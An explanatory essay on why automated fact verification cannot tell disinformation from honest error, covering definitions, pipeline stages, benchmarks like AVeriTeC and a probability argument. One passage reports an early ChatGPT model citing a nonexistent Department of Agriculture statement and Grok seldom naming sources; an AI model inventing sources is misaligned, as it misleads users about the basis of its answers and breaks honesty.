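# Why fact verification usually does not separate disinformation from honest error

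## Claims, verdicts and the difference between disinformation and honest error

Automated fact verification software takes a factual statement, retrieves documents or data that bear on it, and predicts whether they support or contradict it. The research began as an attempt to reduce the workload of journalists, who check claims by hand. Thorne and Vlachos (2018) report in *Automated Fact Checking*, an early survey, that a professional needs anywhere from under an hour to a few days to check one claim. Most of the research aims to limit misinformation, and people often expect it to help against disinformation too, which in ordinary speech means falsehoods spread to deceive.

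Suppose the polling stations in a town close at 8 p.m. on election day, and three people post the same sentence online: "Polls close at 6 p.m. on Tuesday." One is a clerk who misread a notice. Another is an operator (a person or organisation that directs accounts or AI models to publish content) who wants people to miss the vote. The third is a neighbour who believes the sentence and reshares it so that her friends will not be late. In a real case before Britain's 2017 general election, an image circulated under the BBC's logo with the false claim that voting ran over two days and that the right day depended on the voter's party, according to *Understanding Information Disorder*, First Draft's guide for journalists.

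### Claim, evidence, verdict

A claim is a statement about the world that someone can check against evidence. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) gives two examples of statements that do not qualify. "I woke up at 7 am today" fails because nobody can collect the evidence, and "cubist art is beautiful" fails because it is a matter of taste. The sentence about the polls qualifies because election offices publish polling hours.

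Evidence means the documents, passages or data that a system retrieves and compares with the claim. Most systems, as Guo and colleagues describe them, retrieve evidence from a source that their builders trust, such as Wikipedia or search engine results. The system treats a claim as true if it agrees with that evidence. The verdict is the resulting label: supported, refuted, or not enough evidence. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because in many cases the system does not assess the evidence itself. If the only page retrieved were an old one from a year when the polls did close at 6, the system would label the false sentence supported.

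Given the right page, the verdict on the polling sentence is "refuted" for all three posters. The same is true when the speaker is famous and the checker is human. Guo and colleagues open their survey with a check by the American organisation PolitiFact of Donald Trump's claim, in a presidential debate in September 2020, that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs and that Barack Obama and Joe Biden had brought back none. PolitiFact found a gain of about 450,000 under Trump before the pandemic and of 916,000 under Obama, counting from the start of the recovery, and rated the statement false. This evidence is all about employment, so it cannot settle whether Trump misremembered a number or knew his claim was false.

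### Two ways of using the words

Misinformation here means false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone makes or spreads in order to mislead. Honest error is misinformation from someone who believes it and does not mean to mislead. The operator's post is disinformation, and the clerk's and the neighbour's posts are honest errors.

Many writers instead define misinformation as innocent, so that nothing can be both misinformation and disinformation. The best-known version comes from a 2017 report by Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* page about that report defines misinformation as false information shared without meaning harm, and disinformation as false information knowingly shared to cause harm. (A third term, malinformation, covers genuine information shared to cause harm, such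 as leaked private emails.) Some fact-checking research, such as the paper on the *FacTeR-Check* (2021) system, also treats the two terms as mutually exclusive. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, a report from the charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster, think that academics now broadly accept this usage. They add that some languages, including French and Spanish, do not have the distinction.

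Experts' support for a definition of misinformation that excludes disinformation depends on how they are asked. In the winter of 2022–23, *A survey of expert views on misinformation* gave 150 academics six definitions to choose from. The most popular, with 43%, was "false and misleading information", with no mention of intent; 30% chose the same words followed by "spread unintentionally". In total, about six in ten picked a definition that left intent out. Researchers who use qualitative methods were much more likely to include intent than those who use quantitative ones. A later study, *Structured expert elicitation on disinformation, misinformation, and malign influence*, showed 42 experts a pair of definitions modelled on Wardle and Derakhshan's and asked whether they agreed. Most did, though more strongly with the definition of disinformation than with that of misinformation. The two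 results are compatible, because a person can accept the exclusive definition when shown it and still use "misinformation" as the general word. The second study attributes the weaker support for its definition of misinformation to many people using the word this way.

In *Misinformation*, a review of the concept, Zeng and Brennen (2023) present both sides of the dispute over whether the term should cover only unintended falsehood, and leave it unresolved. Their practical argument for the wider usage is that researchers can seldom establish what a source intended. The exceptions they give are satirical news sites and propaganda campaigns, so a study limited to unintended falsehood would have to drop many of its most interesting cases.

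That argument is stronger for fact-checkers. As Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues acknowledge, they do not always know when they begin whether a piece of content is misinformation or disinformation, or even whether it is false. Under the exclusive usage, they have no word for a false claim whose intent is unknown. Calling the polling post misinformation would mean declaring, without evidence, that its author did not intend to deceive. A guide for residents from the City of San Diego sensibly treats disinformation as a subset of misinformation, recommends "misinformation" when the intent is unknown, and warns that the intent is often impossible to determine. Some recent definitions fall between the two usages. QUT's *Mis/Disinformation* (2025), an explainer from an Australian university, says misinformation is "not necessarily" created or shared with intent to deceive, which is the wider usage,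 but adds in the next sentence that the person sharing it often believes it.

Choosing the wider usage does not remove every difficulty. For one thing, disinformation and honest error do not exhaust misinformation between them. First Draft recounts the case of Christopher Blair, who in 2016 started a Facebook page to make fun of the far right and put at least 14 disclaimers on it, one of which read "Nothing on this page is real." Readers believed the stories anyway. Blair did not believe what he wrote, so it was no honest error, and if the disclaimers were sincere it was not disinformation either. (Most of the 150 academics would not have counted satire as misinformation in the first place.)

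Intent also belongs to the person who acts, and many people can pass on the same sentence. First Draft's *One year on, we're still not recognizing the complexity of information disorder*, Wardle and Derakhshan's summary of their report, notes that different people may think up, produce and distribute a message. If the neighbour copied the operator's post, her resharing is an honest error, even though it helps spread his claim. It seems best to judge each act of posting by the intent of the person who posts, and to treat the origin of the sentence as a separate matter. First Draft describes this kind of resharing as disinformation turning into misinformation. The panel of 42 noted that the reverse can also happen, when someone picks up an innocent mistake and spreads it on purpose.

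The definitions also disagree about the state of mind that disinformation requires. Wardle and Derakhshan require an intent to harm, the FacTeR-Check paper requires an intent to deceive, and Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues require knowledge that the content is false, usually with a political or social purpose. The operator is an easy case because he meets all three definitions. Philosophers have built accounts of disinformation around harder cases, and lawmakers have their own definitions. In *Misunderstanding Misinformation*, Wardle (2023) herself calls the scheme "overly simple" and complains that researchers focus so much on labelling single posts that they miss the pattern the posts form together.

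### What fact-checking cannot distinguish

Thorne and Vlachos use the words in the wider sense. To them, misinformation is information that may be inaccurate or incomplete, and disinformation is misinformation with a malicious motive to mislead. They conclude, "Fact checking can help detect misinformation, but not distinguish it from disinformation." In other words, fact-checking cannot identify which of the misinformation it finds was meant to mislead.

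Guo and colleagues repeat the sentence almost word for word and add that the difference is "a question of intent". Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger (2024), in *Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?*, make the same point and cite Guo and colleagues for it. The agreement is less independent than it may look, because Vlachos is an author of both surveys. None of the three works tests the statement in an experiment. The statement follows from definitions, since fact-checking assesses whether a claim is true, and that does not depend on the motive for making it.

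The statement rules out inferring the poster's intent from the verdict alone. The verdict is a function V(c, E) of the claim c and the retrieved evidence E. The clerk, the operator and the neighbour all supply the same c, and the system retrieves the same E, the page with the voting hours, so V(c, E) is the same for all three. A better search engine or a more capable model would make it more likely that "refuted" is the correct label, but it would not make the label differ between the clerk and the operator.

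Intent may still be discoverable by other means. In the British example, an innocent explanation is hard to believe because the BBC's logo appears on something the BBC did not make, which a check of the voting date would not address. Researchers have also begun to label texts for intent directly, as in the corpus behind *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (2026). Falsehood may also be a weak clue to intent. Velutharambath and colleagues allow that people may lie more often about things that are false, but their working hypothesis is that the correlation is far from perfect.

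Some systems called fact-checking systems retrieve no evidence. Thorne and Vlachos describe one that predicts whether a claim is true from the way it is written, and another that adds information about the speaker and the medium. Their inputs are no longer just c and E, so the argument above does not apply to them as it stands. Velutharambath and colleagues ask whether a system that judges truth from wording might be picking up the style of people who are lying. If it is, its output carries some information about intent, but nobody reading the label "false" could tell how much that style contributed to it.

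### Is it false, does it mislead, did someone mean it to?

Treating these questions as one causes some of the confusion in this area. Whoever posts the polling sentence, it is false and likely to leave a reader with a false belief about when to vote. Only the answer to the last question depends on who posts it. For other content, the answers differ in other ways.

Content can be false but mislead people only slightly. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues reviewed 112 of Full Fact's checks, from January 2025 to March 2026, on content that AI had made or altered, or might have. Every item was false in some way, but they judged that 18 left people with an understanding that was only narrowly inaccurate. These included fake imagery of a real attack on a train at Huntingdon, in England.

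Accurate figures can also mislead. First Draft reproduces a *New York Times* chart comparing the number of appeals court judges confirmed under Obama and under Trump, 15 against 24, with a drawing of a judge's gavel for each president. The numbers were right, but the gavels were out of proportion, and Trump's should have been less than twice the size of Obama's. A system that checked the figures would find them supported, while a reader who went by the picture would get the wrong idea. The chart doesn't show whether anyone at the newspaper intended that. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) lists "correct but misleading" among the kinds of claim that a choice between correct and incorrect handles badly. It is hard to do better. Wardle recalls that an engineer at a large technology company once asked her to define "misleading" and she could not, because the answer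 depends on how much of a quotation is missing, or on how far cropping a photograph changes its meaning.

Even experts sometimes confuse whether a claim is misleading with whether the person spreading it knows it is false. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues define disinformation by what the people who spread it know. Yet they also find a "broad disinformation effect" in 94 of their 112 items, and their test for it is whether the item creates a substantively false or misleading understanding. An honest mistake could pass that test. The confusion matters more when someone proposes to act on the result. *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts* (2023), a study of what researchers say their systems are for, found that limiting misinformation was by far the most common aim, at 78.1%. Another 0.9% concerned detecting falsehood for law enforcement, for instance with truth-telling systems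 in courtrooms. A court that wants to know whether a witness is lying needs to know what the witness believed, and a refuted claim is as consistent with a bad memory as with a lie.

Velutharambath and colleagues point out that the makers of fact-checking datasets typically collect claims without regard to what the author believed or intended, while the makers of deception datasets typically do not record whether the statements are true. Someone who sincerely argues that the Earth is flat would count as wrong in a fact-checking dataset and as honest in a deception dataset. A system trained on such fact-checking data learns from claims, evidence and verdicts, with no label that distinguishes disinformation from honest error.

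## How a fact-verification system reaches its verdict

Fact-verification systems usually work in stages. Guo and colleagues divide the work into choosing claims to check, retrieving evidence, predicting a verdict and writing a justification. The system starts with a claim c and a large collection of documents D. It selects a small set of evidence E from D and predicts a label y = V(c, E). A mistake in an early stage usually causes errors in later ones, because V uses only the c and E it receives.

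### Choosing a claim and rewriting it

No system checks every sentence on a platform, so most look for check-worthy claims, meaning those whose truth the general public would want to know. Guo and colleagues give the example that "over six million Americans had COVID-19 in January" qualifies and "water is wet" does not. Some systems decide yes or no for each claim, while others rank claims by importance. Rumour detectors also use signals such as likes and reposts. The choice is partly subjective, since the general public may care little about a falsehood that harms a small minority. It also depends on timing, so a claim about polling is urgent on the eve of an election but hardly worth checking a week later.

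Posts are seldom in a form a system can check. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 2 on Claim Normalization* (Sundriyal, Chakraborty and Nakov, 2025) describes a contest in turning informal, noisy posts into short, verifiable statements. Human annotators did similar work for AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that much current research relies on. The guidelines published in *AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) replace "we" with "Nigeria" in a claim about 21 million unemployed young people, because the speaker was a Nigerian presidential candidate.

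"Polls close at 6 p.m. on Tuesday" lacks a place and a date. For a town called Ashby, c might be "Polling stations in Ashby close at 6 p.m. on 3 November 2026" after rewriting. If the neighbour had added "don't be late!" and the operator had posted from a week-old account, the rewriting would drop both details because neither affects when the polls close.

### Retrieving evidence

Older methods of finding evidence, such as TF-IDF and BM25, rank documents by the words they share with the claim, and give rare words more weight. Newer systems try to match meanings. A neural network turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. In an example from *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), word matching failed because the claim was that a drug "inhibits" tumour growth,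 while the relevant abstract used "suppresses". Embeddings are not always better, however. On AVeriTeC's claims, plain TF-IDF found more of the relevant documents in its top five than either of two strong systems from a 2025 contest.

Searching for a claim's own words often misses the evidence needed to test it, so many systems write questions first. The baseline system that Schlichtkrull and colleagues built for AVeriTeC used a prompt beginning "Outrageously", followed by the speaker's name, the claim and an invitation to list critical questions. They found that the hostile tone produced better searches. The speaker's name is used here only to help find documents. Good questions are still hard to write. In 20 cases they checked by hand, the system's questions led to useful evidence for 9, while the human annotators' questions would have done so for 16.

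A good question for Ashby would be "When do polling stations in Ashby close on 3 November?" Suppose the search returns three pages: the election office's notice, which lists hours from 7 a.m. to 8 p.m.; a page about early-voting sites, which close at 6 p.m.; and an old notice from a year when the polls did close at 6 p.m. A modern system might well keep all three. The system described in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025) cuts documents into chunks of about 2,000 characters and finds the 40 whose embeddings are closest to the claim. It then keeps 10, balancing closeness against variety, and adds the text around each. The resulting text can reach 60,000 characters, or about 33 pages.

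Other systems search the live web and can do so more than once. In Putta, Devasier and Li's *ClaimCheck* (2025), a language model writes the queries, summarises each article, discards unhelpful ones and decides whether to search again. Neither design guarantees that the pages are accurate, and someone may have planted a page for the system to find.

### Predicting the label

Most systems treat verdict prediction as natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The evidence is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. The system labels the claim "supported" if the evidence entails it, "refuted" if the evidence contradicts it, and "not enough evidence" otherwise.

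The election office's notice contradicts the claim about Ashby, because it gives the closing time as 8, not 6. The early-voting page neither entails nor contradicts the claim. The same is true of the old notice, because it is about another election, but a system that overlooks the date will take it as support.

The verdict then depends on how the system combines its evidence. The AVeriTeC baseline judged each piece separately and then applied a fixed rule. It labelled a claim "supported" if every relevant piece supported it, "refuted" if every one contradicted it, and "conflicting evidence" if there were some of each. A single misread notice would therefore turn a plain refutation in Ashby into a conflict. Schlichtkrull and colleagues often saw mistakes of this kind. Even with evidence selected by humans, only about 10% of the baseline's "conflicting" labels were correct. Later systems give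 a large language model all the evidence at once. All the teams in a 2026 contest on claims with images did so, as Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*. Ullrich and Drchal's model rates each possible label from 1 to 5, and the system picks the one rated highest.

"Refuted" means that the evidence at hand contradicts the claim, though sometimes missing evidence is enough for the label. The AVeriTeC guidelines let annotators refute "Shakira is Canadian" because so much is known about the singer and none of it connects her with Canada. For the claim that Kenya's Covid curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence, the guidelines recommend "not enough evidence", since an earlier curfew might have left no trace online. In both cases, annotators judge what evidence would exist if the claim were true or false,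 and they don't need to consider what the speaker believed.

### Writing a justification

The simplest justification is a list of the evidence. Guo and colleagues consider this weak because it omits the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the verdict. They also distinguish plausible justifications, which convince readers, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the system reached its verdict.

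For Ashby, a good justification might read: "The election office gives 8 p.m. as the closing time on 3 November. The 6 p.m. closing time applies to early-voting sites." This is more informative than the label alone and suggests how someone could have made the mistake honestly. It does not establish that anyone did, because an operator who wanted a believable falsehood could have used the early-voting hours on purpose.

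A correct label can also come with a worthless justification. Schlichtkrull and colleagues asked an early ChatGPT model to check a claim about the vitamins in a cup of dandelion greens. It correctly answered "supported" but cited a US Department of Agriculture statement that does not exist. Better models still often fail to name their sources. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) studied 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 in which users of X (formerly Twitter) asked the platform's AI assistant, Grok, to check a post. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% mentioned unnamed reports or searches, and the rest offered no support.

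### From altered sentences to real claims

Researchers train and test fact-verification systems on collections of labelled claims. The best-known early collection is FEVER, from 2018. Its makers derived claims from Wikipedia and produced the refuted ones by altering existing sentences. Each claim had one of three labels: supported, refuted or not enough information. According to Usmanova and colleagues, the contest built on FEVER established the two-step design of retrieving evidence and then judging the claim. FEVER's false claims were made up for the collection, and nobody had believed or spread them, so the data contained no honest error or disinformation to tell apart.

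AVeriTeC contains claims that people actually made. Schlichtkrull and colleagues started from 8,000 articles by fact-checkers. One annotator extracted each claim, rewrote it where necessary and recorded its speaker, publisher, date and location. A second wrote questions, answered them from web pages and chose a verdict. Where possible, the pages had to predate the claim, so that the evidence would not include the fact-check itself. A third annotator saw only the claim, questions and answers, and independently chose a verdict. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated both steps, and if they differed again, the claim was dropped. The final dataset has 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, with an average of 2.6 questions per claim. About a quarter of the claims had gone through the process twice. A fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", also covers claims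 that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues introduced the third annotator's blind check partly because labels in some older datasets rested on things like assumptions about the speaker rather than on the recorded evidence. The check is meant to remove such labels, which makes AVeriTeC a better test of verification. It also removes one of the few ways a judgment about the speaker, including their intent, could have affected the verdicts.

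To measure how much the labels depend on the annotator, a second group found new evidence for 100 of the claims and labelled them again. Agreement was κ = 0.619, where κ = (p − q) / (1 − q), p is the share of claims on which the annotators agree and q is the share expected by chance. This version of κ sets q to 1/4 because there are four labels, so the annotators agreed on about 71% of the claims. (Another version, which estimates q from how common each label is, gives 0.503.) Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this agreement substantial, and it compares well with similar datasets. Still, annotators who found their own evidence for the same real claim chose different labels more than a quarter of the time, even though the dataset excludes claims on which annotators repeatedly disagreed.

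### Scoring the verdict and the evidence together

A system can guess the right label for a bad reason. If it labels the Ashby claim "refuted" because of a page about parking, the label is correct by luck. The AVeriTeC score gives no credit for this. A claim counts as correct only if the label matches the annotators' label and the evidence is similar enough to theirs:

score = (number of claims with the right label and u ≥ λ) / (number of all claims)

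Here u measures how well the system's questions and answers match the annotators', and λ is a threshold. In the original version, a program matches each of the annotators' question-and-answer pairs with at most one of the system's, choosing the matches that give the highest total similarity. It then divides that total by the number of pairs the annotators wrote. Similarity is measured with METEOR, a formula that mainly compares words. The recommended value of λ was 0.25.

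Comparing words is a crude way to compare evidence. To check a claim about drinking in South Africa, one annotator asked where the country ranked in Africa, and another asked how much the average person drank. Either question might help check the claim, but they share few words. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues compared evidence from two groups of human annotators, the average similarity was 0.22, below the threshold they recommended for machines.

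The organisers changed the measure for the 2025 contest. A language model now splits the annotators' evidence into small facts and checks how many of them the system's evidence covers (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025, *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*). This changed the ranking greatly. Ullrich and Drchal, whose system won, to their surprise, reprint the results under both measures. The organisers' baseline had the highest old score, 0.50, and tied for the lowest new score, 0.20. Ullrich and Drchal note that teams could raise the old score by submitting the same evidence more than once. That is a good reason to prefer the new measure, but a ranking that depends so heavily on the measure deserves some caution.

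### Why most of the labels are "refuted"

In AVeriTeC's test set, 62.0% of the claims are refuted and 25.5% are supported, although the dataset includes every claim that fact-checkers rated true in the period it covers. Journalists mostly choose to check claims that they suspect are false or misleading. Wack and Warren cite a count in which "True" and "Mostly True" made up 11% of verdicts at PolitiFact and 29% at Snopes, another American fact-checking site. In the image dataset used for the 2026 contest, 95.3% of the training claims and 78.1% of the test claims are refuted. A program that always answered "refuted" would get 62% of AVeriTeC's test labels right.

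The posts that ordinary people doubt are quite different from the claims in fact-checkers' archives. Grok gave a clear true or false verdict on 19,042 of the posts in Wack and Warren's final sample, and judged 51.4% of them true. Grok can be wrong, but in a smaller sample, a second AI system with web search agreed with 84% of its "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, among the posts it could resolve. X's own crowdsourced checking system, Community Notes, never displays notes confirming that a post is accurate, although contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the questioned posts.

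This difference affects how far one can trust the label "refuted". Suppose a system uses only the labels "refuted" and "supported", and mislabels a fifth of false claims and a fifth of true ones. Among 620 false and 255 true claims, roughly the proportions in AVeriTeC's test set, it labels 496 false claims and 51 true ones "refuted", so 91% of those labels are correct. Among 500 false and 500 true claims, it labels 400 false and 100 true ones "refuted", so only 80% are correct. In the second case, one in five people whose posts it labels "refuted" would have been right, which matters to anyone asking whether they meant to deceive. Real systems may do worse, because Usmanova and colleagues found that models tend to overuse "refuted" on AVeriTeC.

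### How well current systems do

*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) reports that the winner of the first AVeriTeC contest scored 63% and that most of the leading entries used large models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. The winner of the second contest, a year later, scored 33%. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) explains that this contest aimed at systems that others could reproduce and run cheaply. Teams could use only models with public weights, on a single graphics card with 23 gigabytes of memory, and had about a minute per claim.

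The test claims and the evidence measure changed in 2025 along with the rules, so the results don't show that fact verification got worse. The limit on models may have had little effect. Ullrich and Drchal tried several models on the same retrieved evidence from AVeriTeC's development set, a portion kept for tuning. GPT-4o scored 0.40, and Qwen3, a much smaller model that met the contest's limits, scored 0.42.

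In the 2026 contest, teams checked claims that come with images and could use any model. The winner scored 0.5455 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, just ahead of a system using Gemini 3 Pro at 0.5369. A system built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 came third with 0.3466, and the baseline scored 0.1136. The choice of model therefore does not determine the score on its own. The organisers also supplied a store of documents that included the pages the annotators had used, whereas a system searching the open web has no guarantee that the right page exists.

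The 2026 winner's score of 0.5455 does not show that it was better than the 2025 winner, because the two were tested on different claims, with a different mix of labels and a different threshold for the evidence. The score also depends on an automatic judge of evidence that Cao and colleagues found to agree only weakly with people. Human raters' scores for how fully a system's evidence covered the annotators' evidence correlated at 0.50 with each other and at 0.31 with the automatic judge's. For the winning team's evidence, the correlation between human raters and the judge was only 0.06. Cao and colleagues attribute this partly to the team submitting text alone, which people often thought sufficient.

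Some systems report plain accuracy, the share of labels that are correct regardless of the evidence, which gives much higher scores. ClaimCheck gets 76.4% on AVeriTeC's development set, using a small model and live web search limited to pages older than the claim. This is not directly comparable with 0.33, which comes from a different set of claims and counts a correct label only when the evidence is good enough. Always answering "refuted" on the set ClaimCheck used would score 61%.

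For a fairer comparison, Usmanova and colleagues ran nine models on the same four datasets in August 2026. No model was best on all four. One entry from the 2025 AVeriTeC contest correctly labelled 70% of the claims in a biomedical dataset but only 37% of those in a dataset of social media posts about climate. A simple statistical model given only the wording of each claim, with no evidence, reached 60% on the climate posts. The correct label can apparently often be predicted from a post's phrasing, so a system can score well on that dataset without checking any facts.

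Some of the labels are also doubtful. Two AI models reviewed 40 supposed errors by the systems, and both rated the original label as wrong or debatable in 38% of them. One example was a sarcastic post claiming that scientists had proved global warming to be fake news. Its label is "refuted", which is correct if the post is read literally, but its author was mocking people who deny climate change.

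The most consistent finding was that accuracy rose when Usmanova and colleagues replaced the documents that the systems had retrieved with gold evidence, which human annotators had selected. The gain was 14 to 22 percentage points for the two Llama 3.1 models (Meta, 2024) that they tested this way across all four datasets.

Usmanova and colleagues repeated the test on 63 AVeriTeC claims with a much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It labelled 55 correctly with gold evidence, 51 with no evidence and only 24 with evidence from a simple word-matching search. When the model could request a second search, the 24 rose to 30. They conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck even for the best models. That seems right for the search method they used, which is primitive by current standards. The model may have labelled 51 claims correctly without evidence because its training data contained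 the answers, since the original AVeriTeC claims date from 2020 and 2021 and many of the fact-checks are online. Its training data could not have supplied Ashby's opening hours in this way.

### Frontier models as fact-checkers

The 2025 contest's limits excluded the strongest models of the time, and newer models have done much better on some tasks. *SciTrue* (2026), an entry to a contest on scientific claims, combined several models and scored 93.5 on the claims provided for tuning. The score rose to 96.2 when the team added GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, which did better than any other single model. In the official test, SciTrue came first or tied for first in every category. The team attributes most of the remaining errors to the benchmark. The team also found that the order of the published data revealed the labels, and corrected for this.

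Claims that take several steps of reasoning were harder for the models of 2025. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) tested 16 models on such claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 66.5%, followed by OpenAI's o3 with 65.0%, while GPT-4o reached 51.0%. Other models have since overtaken all three.

The largest test used political claims, though with older models. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 could reproduce PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims on its six-point scale. It measured performance with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases of a label and wrong uses of it. Standard models without help scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Built-in reasoning added little, and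 web search gave moderate gains. When the models also received summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best score rose to 0.90. But each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so the models largely had to find the right article and copy its rating. That helps only when someone reshares a claim that a fact-checker has already dealt with.

None of these tests lets a model from late 2026 search the web freely to check new political claims, the setup that would probably perform best now. Wack and Warren describe an older study, by Renault and colleagues, that comes closest to testing ordinary use. Three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts that users had asked AI assistants about. Grok-3, a model from 2025, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

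## Why the verdict carries little information about intent

Even a perfect fact-verification system would give the clerk, the operator and the neighbour the same verdict on their sentence about Ashby's polling stations. Simple probability shows how much this rules out and what it leaves open.

### One sentence, many posters

Let D stand for "the person who posted this meant to mislead". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new information, is easiest to use with odds:

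odds of D after an observation = odds of D before it × P(observation | D) / P(observation | not D)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often the observation occurs among deceivers and among honest posters.

Suppose 1,000 people post the Ashby sentence and 100 of them (10%) mean to mislead. The system retrieves the election office's notice for every post and labels the post "refuted". Deceivers and honest posters are both certain to get that label, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability that any given post was meant to mislead stays at 10%.

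Now suppose someone checks the accounts and finds that a few of them also posted false polling hours for other towns that week. If 60% of the 100 deceivers did this and 3% of the 900 honest posters did, a deceiver is 20 times as likely as an honest poster to have done it. The group would contain 60 deceivers and 27 honest posters, so the probability of deceit for an account in it rises from 10% to 60/87, or about 69%. For the other accounts, it falls to about 4%. This one fact changes the probability a lot, although nearly a third of the people in the group would be innocent.

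The 10% in this example is invented. For a real claim, the share of posters who are lying is usually unknown, and the verdict doesn't help estimate it.

The general rule behind the example is the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. If a system computes its verdict y from the claim c and the evidence E alone, then

I(D; y) ≤ I(D; c, E)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing c and E cannot create information about intent that they did not already contain. This holds even for a language model that gives different answers on different runs, as long as the randomness has nothing to do with who posted the claim.

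The right-hand side can be greater than zero. If the search also returned a police statement that a man had been paid to spread false voting hours in Ashby, E would contain a good deal of information about where the sentence came from. A justification could include that information, but the label "refuted" would not convey it, because the system would have used the same label if the only evidence had been a timetable.

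### Comparing different claims

The likelihood ratio is exactly 1 only when everyone posts the same claim and the system retrieves the same evidence. When claims differ, a verdict of "refuted" can raise the probability of deceit, because lies are presumably more common among false claims than among true ones.

Suppose that 1,000 posts each make a different claim, that 50 of them (5%) are meant to mislead, and that 80% of the deceptive posts and 20% of the honest ones are false. A perfect system would refute 40 deceptive posts and 190 honest ones, so the probability that a refuted post is deceptive would be 40/230, or about 17%. That is more than three times the initial 5%, but about five in six refuted posts are still honest. If the system mislabels a fifth of true claims and a fifth of false ones, it refutes 34 deceptive posts and 304 honest ones, and the probability drops to about 10%.

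Bad ratings in fact-checkers' archives carry even less information about intent, because almost every claim there has one. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, collected 20,274 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and 2021. In 2021, fewer than 10% were rated true or mostly true. Since P(D | bad rating) cannot exceed P(D) / P(bad rating), a bad rating from that year could multiply the probability of deceit by at most about 1.11. If 10% of the claims PolitiFact checked that year were lies, a bad rating would raise the probability that a claim was a lie to about 11% at most, even if every lie got a bad rating.

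The 17% in the example above is also an average over very different claims. Hardly anyone who gets a film's release date wrong is trying to deceive, but whoever forged a BBC announcement about voting days probably was. Once we know which claim a post makes, the chance that its poster is lying depends on how many of the people posting that claim are lying, as in the example of the 1,000 posts about Ashby.

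### What the datasets leave out

A system could be trained to predict intent if the training data recorded it, but few datasets do. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2025) brought together 75 datasets with almost 121 million entries and converted their various truthfulness labels into true, false, mixed and unknown. "Unknown" covers claims that are unproven or that come with no information about their truth. None of the four labels indicates what the author believed.

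The datasets also lack much of the context that might help with intent. Eight experts examined a sample of claims from 29 of the datasets and judged that at least half could not be assessed without a search, and that many were too vague even with one. Thibault and colleagues give the example "The senator said the earth is flat", which nobody can check without knowing which senator. They suggest adding each claim's date, author and surrounding text to make its truth easier to assess. Anyone studying intent would need the same details. AVeriTeC, the collection of real claims described earlier, records speakers and dates but has no label for intent.

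In *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information*, Sun, Yim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 55 articles on detecting and correcting false medical text. They excluded intent detection from the review, explaining that deliberate and accidental falsehoods are hard to tell apart without information about the author's intent.

It may also be that nobody asks for the label because many papers never settle what their verdicts are for. *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts* examined the introductions of 100 highly cited papers on fact-checking and related tasks. Most aimed to limit misinformation, but 56% described the intended use only vaguely. In 31% the system would identify possible misinformation, with no word on what would happen to it next. Another 19% presented the system as a way to fight misinformation without explaining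 how anyone would use it, and 14% had it produce refutations without making clear whether it would assist human fact-checkers or replace them. (Some papers did more than one of these.)

About half of the clearer proposals named the people who would use the output, but almost none of the vague ones did. The intended user matters because correcting a claim and punishing someone for it require different information. An editor correcting Ashby's polling hours needs only the notice the system found, while a platform that wants to ban liars also needs evidence of intent. If a paper says only that it aims to "identify misinformation", readers cannot tell whether the missing label for intent is a defect.

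### Why fact-checkers avoid the word "lie"

Labels for intent are scarce partly because labelers would need to know what each author believed, and they can seldom find out. PolitiFact reports that it often has trouble identifying the originators of fake news and rarely gets a reply when it asks them for comment.

Paul Horner, who ran several fake news sites during the 2016 American election campaign, wrote that protesters at Trump rallies were being paid $3,500. He later told the *Washington Post* that he had known this was untrue. According to PolitiFact, Trump then repeated at a rally the claim that protesters were being paid. Horner's admission is evidence only about his own intent, and even that is not entirely clear, since he described the story both as a parody and as something that could make him money if people believed it.

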